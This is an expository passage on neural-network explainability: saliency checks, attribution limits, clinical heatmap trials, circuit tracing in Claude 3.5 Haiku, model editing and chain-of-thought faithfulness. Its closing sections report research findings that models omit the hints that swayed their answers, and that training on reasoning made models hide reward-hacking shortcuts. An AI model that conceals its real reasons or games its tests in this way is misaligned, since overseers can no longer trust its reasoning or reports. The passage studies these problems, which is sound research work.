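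In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a lot. Maps of plain gradients changed a lot, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, hardly changed.

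In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so the networks could only memorize them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. If the shuffled labels had been doctors' diagnoses, such a map could not have explained how a scan relates to the right diagnosis.

After the weights were scrambled, the integrated gradients map still showed the bird, but the ranking of pixels by signed score no longer resembled the original. The bird remained visible partly because the formula multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image shows through whatever the weights are.

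*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the task. It trained networks on images of two objects to classify one or the other. Guided Backpropagation passed on this task because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. In a photograph of one object, there is little else for a map to highlight, which may be part of why the method had failed before.

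Developers have since run the scrambling test on their own methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its maps change significantly as the weights become random, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps made before and after scrambling for an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret. This is progress, but the test is easy to pass, since a program that used the weights to generate a random pattern would pass perfectly without explaining anything.

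### No better than a guess

A user may want to know whether slightly raising an input would raise the output, or whether the input matters at all near a given case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for answering such questions.

Two models with a single input show why. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. In one model, the output always equals the input. In the other, the output rises to 1.2 at an input of 0.8, then falls to 1 at an input of 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so both methods must give the input a score of 1. But a slightly larger input would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, and you can't tell from the score which model you have.

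The theorem covers any rule for turning a score into an answer. Say the rule has to detect models whose output falls. Its sensitivity is how often it detects them, and its specificity is how often it correctly clears models whose output rises, each for the least favorable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falls" scores 0 and 1. No rule based on the attribution can beat these. The theorem has four conditions:

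- The scores add up to the difference from the baseline. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each score depends only on that input's function.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a flexible family, which can behave one way near the case and bend differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify. Linear models don't, and attributions describe those correctly.
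- The user knows only the score, and the rule has to work for every model in the family.

Because of the last condition, attributions might still do better on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. On tables of data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but nobody could have known in advance when they would. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. However, the image tests were about single pixels, and a doctor looking at a heatmap is more likely to care about a region.

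Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the network repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and you want to detect a change of more than 1 percent when an input moves by up to 5 percent. By their formula, *n* random queries will find such a change with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries find it 92 percent of the time. The number of queries needed grows quickly if several inputs can change together. For ten inputs, they estimate about 20,000.

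*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a limit on ranking correlated features by importance. The central proof is four lines long and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose the results of two blood tests nearly always rise and fall together, and developers train a network twice from different random starting weights. The two versions predict equally well, but one relies mainly on the first test and the other on the second. A ranking faithful to each version must reverse between them, so any ranking that stays the same is wrong about one. Leaving the two tests unranked avoids the problem. Operators of a store that retrains a network should therefore expect some explanations to change even where the predictions do not.

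Researchers still use the older methods despite these results. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that researchers in the field now routinely publish SHAP scores, and warns that such explanations can be unstable. Clinicians also like them, though one interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. Another approved of a SHAP chart because its top factor, a blood marker of heart strain, "matches what I would have guessed". This match makes the explanation plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but is weak evidence that it is faithful.

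### Clinicians and a biased model

An explanation might help people even if it describes the network imperfectly. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), reports the best-known trial of this. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

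Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that assigned a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The accuracies below are the reported baseline plus the reported changes.

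| | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good. Heatmaps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. Even a 7.2-point reduction would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

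The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the biased predictions. To do so, a clinician had to understand what the heatmap represented, recognize that the highlighted area was irrelevant, and discount the number beside it. The study used an online survey, so doctors treating real patients might be more careful or more rushed.

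### When heatmaps helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomized experiments with better results. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. All of them saw a quality score from an AI system, and some also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with a score and, for some, a heatmap.

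Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on normal and abnormal images so that the many normal ones don't dominate. Heatmaps raised it from 88.6 to 96.3 percent for the factory workers and from 79.1 to 83.8 percent for the radiologists. In both experiments, people without heatmaps did worse than the AI alone, which scored 95.6 percent on the circuit boards and 82.2 on the X-rays.

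The two groups improved in different ways, as you can see from how often they followed the AI.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, when the AI was right | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers, when the AI was wrong | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists, when the AI was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists, when the AI was wrong | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The factory workers became better at telling good advice from bad, while the radiologists followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The radiologists found 90.4 percent of lesions with or without heatmaps, so their improvement came from fewer false alarms. The figures imply about 10 false alarms among the 43 clear X-rays with heatmaps and about 14 without. They also imply that the AI was wrong about only five X-rays, so the radiologists' greater willingness to follow bad advice may be due to chance.

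A likely reason for the difference is that factory workers could check what the heatmap showed. It marked where a board differed from a faultless one, and a worker could look there and see whether a component was missing. The heatmap was useful because it directed workers to evidence they could judge without knowing how the AI had arrived at its score. A lung lesion is harder to confirm by looking, and in Jabbour's study the biased model's heatmaps highlighted nothing relevant to the diagnosis.

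An explanation can also raise accuracy just by being persuasive. Suppose it makes people follow an AI's yes-or-no advice 10 percentage points more often, whether or not the advice is right. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, people gain 9 points and lose 1, so their accuracy rises by 8 points. If the AI is right only 40 percent of the time, their accuracy falls by 2 points. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger of persuasive explanations for bad advice.

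Trials therefore need to include plenty of wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only cases in which the AI was right, so the whole benefit could come from persuading people to follow its advice. They acknowledge that they didn't test wrong advice and call for studies of different kinds of error.

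*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that AI improved on unaided human performance in 76 of the 87 studies that compared the two, but that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. The evidence that an accurate AI helps clinicians is therefore stronger than the evidence that explaining it does.

### Fool's gold or a useful approximation

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that regulators should not require explanations of opaque medical AI. They objected to methods that fit a second, simpler model to a network's outputs, as LIME does, but not to models that are readable from the start.

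Babic and colleagues argue that such explanations can be plausible without being faithful. Doctors then believe they understand the network when they don't, which the researchers call "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. An approximate explanation can also mislead people investigating a mistake.

If explanations were required, developers might also have to give up accurate models that are hard to approximate. Like London, Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for clinical trials of how a system performs in the hands of its users. They point out that most medical AI devices had reached the US market after their manufacturers showed that they were equivalent to an existing device, usually without a trial. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them. Babic and colleagues make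 an exception for decisions about fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where they would accept a less accurate model that everyone can read.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the network's reasoning, just as scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. In one experiment the paper cites, explanations helped people predict how an AI model's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can do that understands something about the model and can better judge how much weight to give its output. An explanation can also help the doctor justify a decision, especially alongside information about how the developers built and tested the system.

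The comparison with science is fair, but scientists usually know where an idealization breaks down. An engineer who usually ignores air resistance knows to include it for a parachute. A doctor looking at a heatmap rarely knows when it is unreliable, though a measure of fit like LIME's would give some indication.

Hatherley and colleagues also rely on the radiology experiment, quoting its conclusion that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heatmaps. The experiment does support the weaker claim that heatmaps can make radiologists more accurate overall.

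Hatherley and colleagues also object to a double standard, because human explanations are often biased too. But that doesn't affect whether doctors do better with the prediction and a heatmap than with the prediction alone. More usefully, they suggest ways to reduce overreliance, such as making doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This would also keep the doctors' opinions independent, which makes disagreement with a network informative.

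The two positions are compatible on policy. Babic and colleagues oppose making explanations compulsory, while Hatherley and colleagues defend them as one tool among several but agree that explanations don't solve opacity. The trials support both positions, since heatmaps helped in some settings but failed to protect clinicians from a badly biased model.

A store that displays attributions should at least state the method, the baseline and how well the explanation fits, because "amino group, +0.5" means little without them. It could also let the chemist delete the amino group and run the network again, the kind of interaction Babic and colleagues recommend for medical AI. The output falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the chemist learns how the network responds to that change, but only a laboratory test can show how the bacteria would respond.

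## Tracing a language model's internal steps

Deleting a chemical group and rerunning the network shows what depends on that group, but not what happens between the input and the output. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published traces of those intermediate steps in its commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. If such traces were complete and accurate, a knowledge store could show them to users much as MYCIN displayed its rules.

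### A readable copy of the neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each of its layers has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a block of neurons processes the information at each position.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to do the neurons' work with units that are easier to label, which they call *features*. They built on Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who had imitated blocks of neurons with wider blocks that use only a few units at a time. In the newer version, a feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. Training minimizes

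Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here y_ℓ is the output of the real neurons at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the features' approximation of it. The first term penalizes the difference between the two. In the second term, aᵢ is how active feature *i* is, and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the size of its output weights. The function tanh levels off at 1, so this term roughly counts the active features, and training keeps most features at zero. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty, and c sets how quickly tanh levels off.

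The largest copy of Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. The copies are imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer model with features, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest predictions.

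### From features to a graph

To study one prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which make up for whatever the features got wrong but which nobody can interpret. They also hold fixed where attention moved information. The input to each feature is then a simple sum, in which feature *s* contributes to feature *t* the amount

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Suppose a "say Austin" feature becomes active when its input exceeds 2. A "Texas" feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, and a "say a capital" feature with an activity of 2 and the same weight contributes 1. The total is 2.5, so "say Austin" becomes active, but neither contribution would have been enough alone.

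These contributions are the arrows of an *attribution graph*, which leads from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program keeps the most influential tenth or so of the features and other nodes, which still account for most of the behavior. The researchers group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the copy, so the researchers test it on the original model. They can suppress a group of features by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its usual value, then see whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They can also swap groups, suppressing one and activating another that they found with a different prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used both tests on Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

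### Austin by way of Texas

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". This suggests that Haiku did not just recall a similar sentence it had memorized, though the graph also shows a shortcut that skips "Texas".

When the researchers suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. The researchers then replaced "Texas" with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

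This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. It also gives a user two claims to look up, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the state's capital. But the trace is not evidence that either claim is true. After the swap, the model took the same kind of step from a state to its capital and reached a wrong answer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in an artificial network whose workings the researchers knew, this kind of copy could turn a chain of steps into a sum of single steps. The penalty on active features encouraged this error. Because the error hides intermediate steps rather than inventing them, it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step. However, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin might be partly an artifact of the copy, and a graph without intermediate steps is weak evidence that the model took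 none.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works like a memorized table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. (Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, a mismatch that the next section takes up.)

Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

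The model also uses the addition table where no sum is written out. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that the measurement would end at minute 45.

Of the three traces, the addition trace comes closest to a justification. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is never off by more than 4 and the last digit is always right, the correct sum must be the number closest to the estimate with that digit. For an estimate of 92 and a final 5, the candidates are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. Someone could test each part separately and have a reason beyond past success to trust the whole. But a calculator would be easier to use, and few topics can be split into parts this easy to check. Even here, Ameisen and colleagues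 at first thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and answered that it could find no record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group. Michael Jordan's name activates those features, so the model answers "Basketball".

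When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

The same mechanism may explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

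A trace like this cannot show that an answer is right, but it can give a user a reason to doubt one. A knowledge store could use it as a warning, like the one a good expert gives when a question is outside their field. Someone would first have to measure, over thousands of names, how often answers are wrong when these features are only weakly active. The traced mechanism is also incomplete. The interventions had to be very strong, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

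### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

The researchers got both clear and unclear results on medical prompts. One prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked for the single most useful symptom to check. The model answered "visual disturbances", and the graph showed an intermediate step representing preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. Suppressing that representation changed the answer to decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile disorders that the model had also represented. A doctor could use this trace much like MYCIN's answer to WHY. For a patient with suspected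 heart trouble, however, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses before suggesting chest pain.

The graph's largest gap is that it shows what information attention moved, but not why attention moved it. Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended and chose "B", which was 1945. The graph contained little more than a feature for text that follows "(b)", so it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

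Error nodes can also hide important steps. In an obfuscated request for malware, they made up nearly everything the graph showed at the scrambled words, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs omit inactive features, although a model may invent an answer because its "can't answer" feature was off. Labels can be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active for all of them.

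Experts needed an hour or two to understand a typical successful graph, not counting the time to test it. At that rate, tracing every query in a store that receives 10,000 a day would take at least 10,000 hours of expert work a day, and most of the graphs would be unsatisfying.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many such methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to neuroscientists who scanned a dead salmon and, with the standard statistics of the time, found brain activity related to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives. The swap from Texas to California is such a test, because a model that had only memorized the sentence about Dallas should not have answered "Sacramento", but most features in most graphs are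 never tested this way.

Outside groups can at least repeat the work. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that several laboratories have replicated and extended it, and the free program *circuit-tracer* builds and tests graphs for models that already have trained features.

### Reading the neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers can mostly read the original neurons. If they can, they don't need a copy. The standard example of a confusing neuron comes from an early image model, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

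In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7 percent more have two related jobs. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The 90 percent estimate comes from preliminary checks, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how one distinguishes one job from two.

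Anthropic's researchers reached a compatible result by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes "John", which is the evangelist's name and the first word of the tool's name, "John the Ripper". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

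A person could understand every neuron a model needs and still not understand the model, because there can be too many neurons to survey. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supported Cammarata's essay with evidence that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models, counting how many neurons each one must keep at every token to predict almost as well as before. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

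Other researchers are more skeptical of the essay. *Media Monitor* cites Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

Newer methods can also find intermediate steps such as "Texas". The Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a model represents at a given layer by averaging, over many texts, how small changes at that layer affect what comes later. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version that finds intermediate steps more reliably. The lens lists concepts but does not by itself show how one led to the next.

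### Against simpler tools

A store's operators might want to detect harmful or unreliable answers without understanding every step. The usual baseline is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to read one property from the model's internal numbers. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on learned features.

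Research on individual neurons has had similar results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their apparent meaning, without labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behavior.

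A trained classifier is usually the better choice when people know what they are looking for and have examples of it, while examining a model's internals is more useful otherwise. Shone and Dunlap's neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that developers had hidden in a model. A store could use classifiers for routine checks and reserve tracing for serious mistakes that nobody can explain.

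Both leading interpretability teams have moved toward more practical work. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly useful problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing whole models to monitoring them and investigating misbehavior. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes tools for examining their internal steps more urgent.

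### Computation without evidence

Even a perfect trace would show how a language model computed a claim, but not the evidence for it. A user who doubts that Dallas is in Texas would see that the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, but the user wants something like a map. MYCIN's HOW command ended at a laboratory result or at something the doctor had typed in. A trace of a language model ends at the model's weights, which don't record which training text supported which claim.

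One reply is that researchers can partly rebuild the link. *Training-data attribution* estimates how an answer would have changed if a particular text had counted for more in training. A common estimate is

influence ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(text)

Each gradient ∇ is the direction in which the weights would move to make the answer, or the text, more probable. H measures how sharply the training error curves, which determines how far the weights would move. If the two directions agree after correcting for this curvature, the text made the answer more likely.

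Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. A training text's influence fell to almost nothing when they reversed the order of its key phrases. So "Austin is the capital of Texas" might have little influence on the answer to a question that mentions Texas first, although it is equally good evidence whichever name comes first.

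The training texts that influence a model's answer can differ from those that state the relevant fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched 160 billion tokens of training text for the sources of a model's factual answers. Their method was best at finding texts that had affected the answers, but a keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the facts. Some influential texts had only reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common. The influential texts and the fact-stating texts overlapped more as models grew, so the gap may be narrowing.

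OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a simpler approach and finds passages in a model's training data that match its output word for word. This works only if the developers make the data available, and a match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that passage. Several matches may also derive from a single source.

A second reply is that people also forget their sources. A chemist may be sure that aromatic amino groups are often mutagenic without remembering where they learned it. That is fair, but the case for trusting such conclusions still depends on track records.

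The most useful reply for a store is that evidence can support an answer without having caused it. A published Ames test supports a model's claim about an impurity whether or not the test was in the model's training data. A store can therefore add sources after the model has answered, as long as it labels them as support for the claim and not as the origin of the answer. This does not work for claims that nobody has published, which are often the reason to consult a network.

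### Editing a fact in the weights

Entries in a knowledge store also need correcting. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes one fact inside a language model.

They first looked for where the model recalls the fact. They scrambled the subject's name, such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model lost the answer, then restored its internal state one place at a time. The answer came back most clearly when they restored certain middle layers at the end of the name. ROME treats a block of neurons there as a lookup table. Its output weights W turn a key *k*, which stands for the subject, into a value *v*, which carries what the model recalls about it. To make the model place the tower in Rome, ROME finds a value *v\** that produces "Rome" and changes the weights to

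W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here *k\** is the key for the Eiffel Tower, and C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by *k\** gives exactly *v\**, so the table now has the new entry.

The formula also shows why other facts can change. For any other key *k*, the output moves by a fraction (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) of the same change. Suppose C is the identity matrix, the tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8). The fraction is then 0.6, so the Louvre's output moves by 60 percent of the change that relocates the tower to Rome. In practice, C reduces this spillover on average but cannot eliminate it for every subject.

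Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. If the tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found that editing methods failed to update such related facts consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Even a good trace of where a model seems to store a fact may also be a poor guide to editing that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that ROME's method for locating facts hardly predicted which layer was best to edit.

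In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a success rate of 38.5 percent on realistic questions for editing methods that had scored about 97 percent in earlier tests. Those tests had fed the model the correct words as it answered. The methods failed drastically after 1,000 edits in a row, and a general-purpose store would need far more corrections than that.

Shone and Dunlap's work suggests why editing is hard. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. They also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If the same holds for ordinary mistakes, a false claim that an editor seems to have deleted could return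 when someone words the question differently.

For now, it is safer to keep the correction outside the model, where Drexler would put detailed knowledge anyway. When a question concerns the correction, the store can add the right statement to the prompt and check the answer against it. But the store has to detect every question the correction affects, even indirectly.

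## A language model's own account of its reasons

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. The trace of its internal steps had shown a different method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the two may differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without that guidance.

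### Before and after the answer

Haiku gave this explanation after it had answered. Many newer models write out their reasoning, often at length, before answering. A language model produces each word from the words before it, so an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but the answer may still not depend on that reasoning.

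Anthropic's traces include examples of both. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal ones. On a problem that required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the trace showed no evidence of it. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it and wrote steps that would lead to it. Someone reading only the text would have trouble telling these cases apart.

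### Planting a hint

Tracing takes hours of expert work for each prompt, so researchers usually test written reasoning without examining the model's internals. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues refined the test with six kinds of hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25 percent of the cases where the model had used one, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

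Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models, most of them recent, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If it switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it relies openly on the hint.

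One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. A third included a fake answer key, a fourth described what an automatic grader expected, and a fifth claimed that someone had obtained the answer key without permission. The sixth only reordered the options. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, or 29 percent.

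The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint in those cases. The stricter method is the one in step 4. The looser method first searched for keywords such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgment.

| Model | Stricter method | Looser method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
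| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

Model size explained little of this variation. The wording of the test seems to matter a lot, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' test and 75 percent in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the company may have updated the model between the two tests.

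The two methods' results differed most for the professor. The looser method found an acknowledgment in 97.3 percent of cases and the stricter one in 53.9 percent, so the reasoning often mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. By the stricter method, models acknowledged the key obtained without permission most often (79.4 percent) and the supposed earlier conversation least often (35.5 percent). This is unfortunate for a knowledge store, because its users are much more likely to mention an opinion or an earlier answer than such a key.

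Some of the apparent concealment may be coincidence. If adding any irrelevant sentence made a model change its answer 6 percent of the time, and about a third of those changes were to the hinted answer, the model would switch to the hinted answer by chance in about 2 percent of runs. That hardly matters for the professor, who influenced about a third of the runs. But the earlier conversation influenced only 11 percent, so nearly a fifth of those cases would have nothing to do with the hint, and reasoning that omitted it would be accurate.

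*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any written account leaves things out, and an omission is not a false statement. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know why the model chose B when it would have chosen C without the hint.

Users may not see a model's reasoning. In cases where a hint influenced the answer, Young used a keyword search and found that about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply leaves out how they reached it. Either way, a store that keeps only final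 answers loses most of the evidence about what influenced them.

### When training acts on the reasoning

Developers might try to improve a model's behavior by training directly on its written reasoning, for example by penalizing bad reasoning. Google estimated the effect by analyzing an existing training run that had put this kind of pressure on a model. The researchers looked for shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results.

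According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

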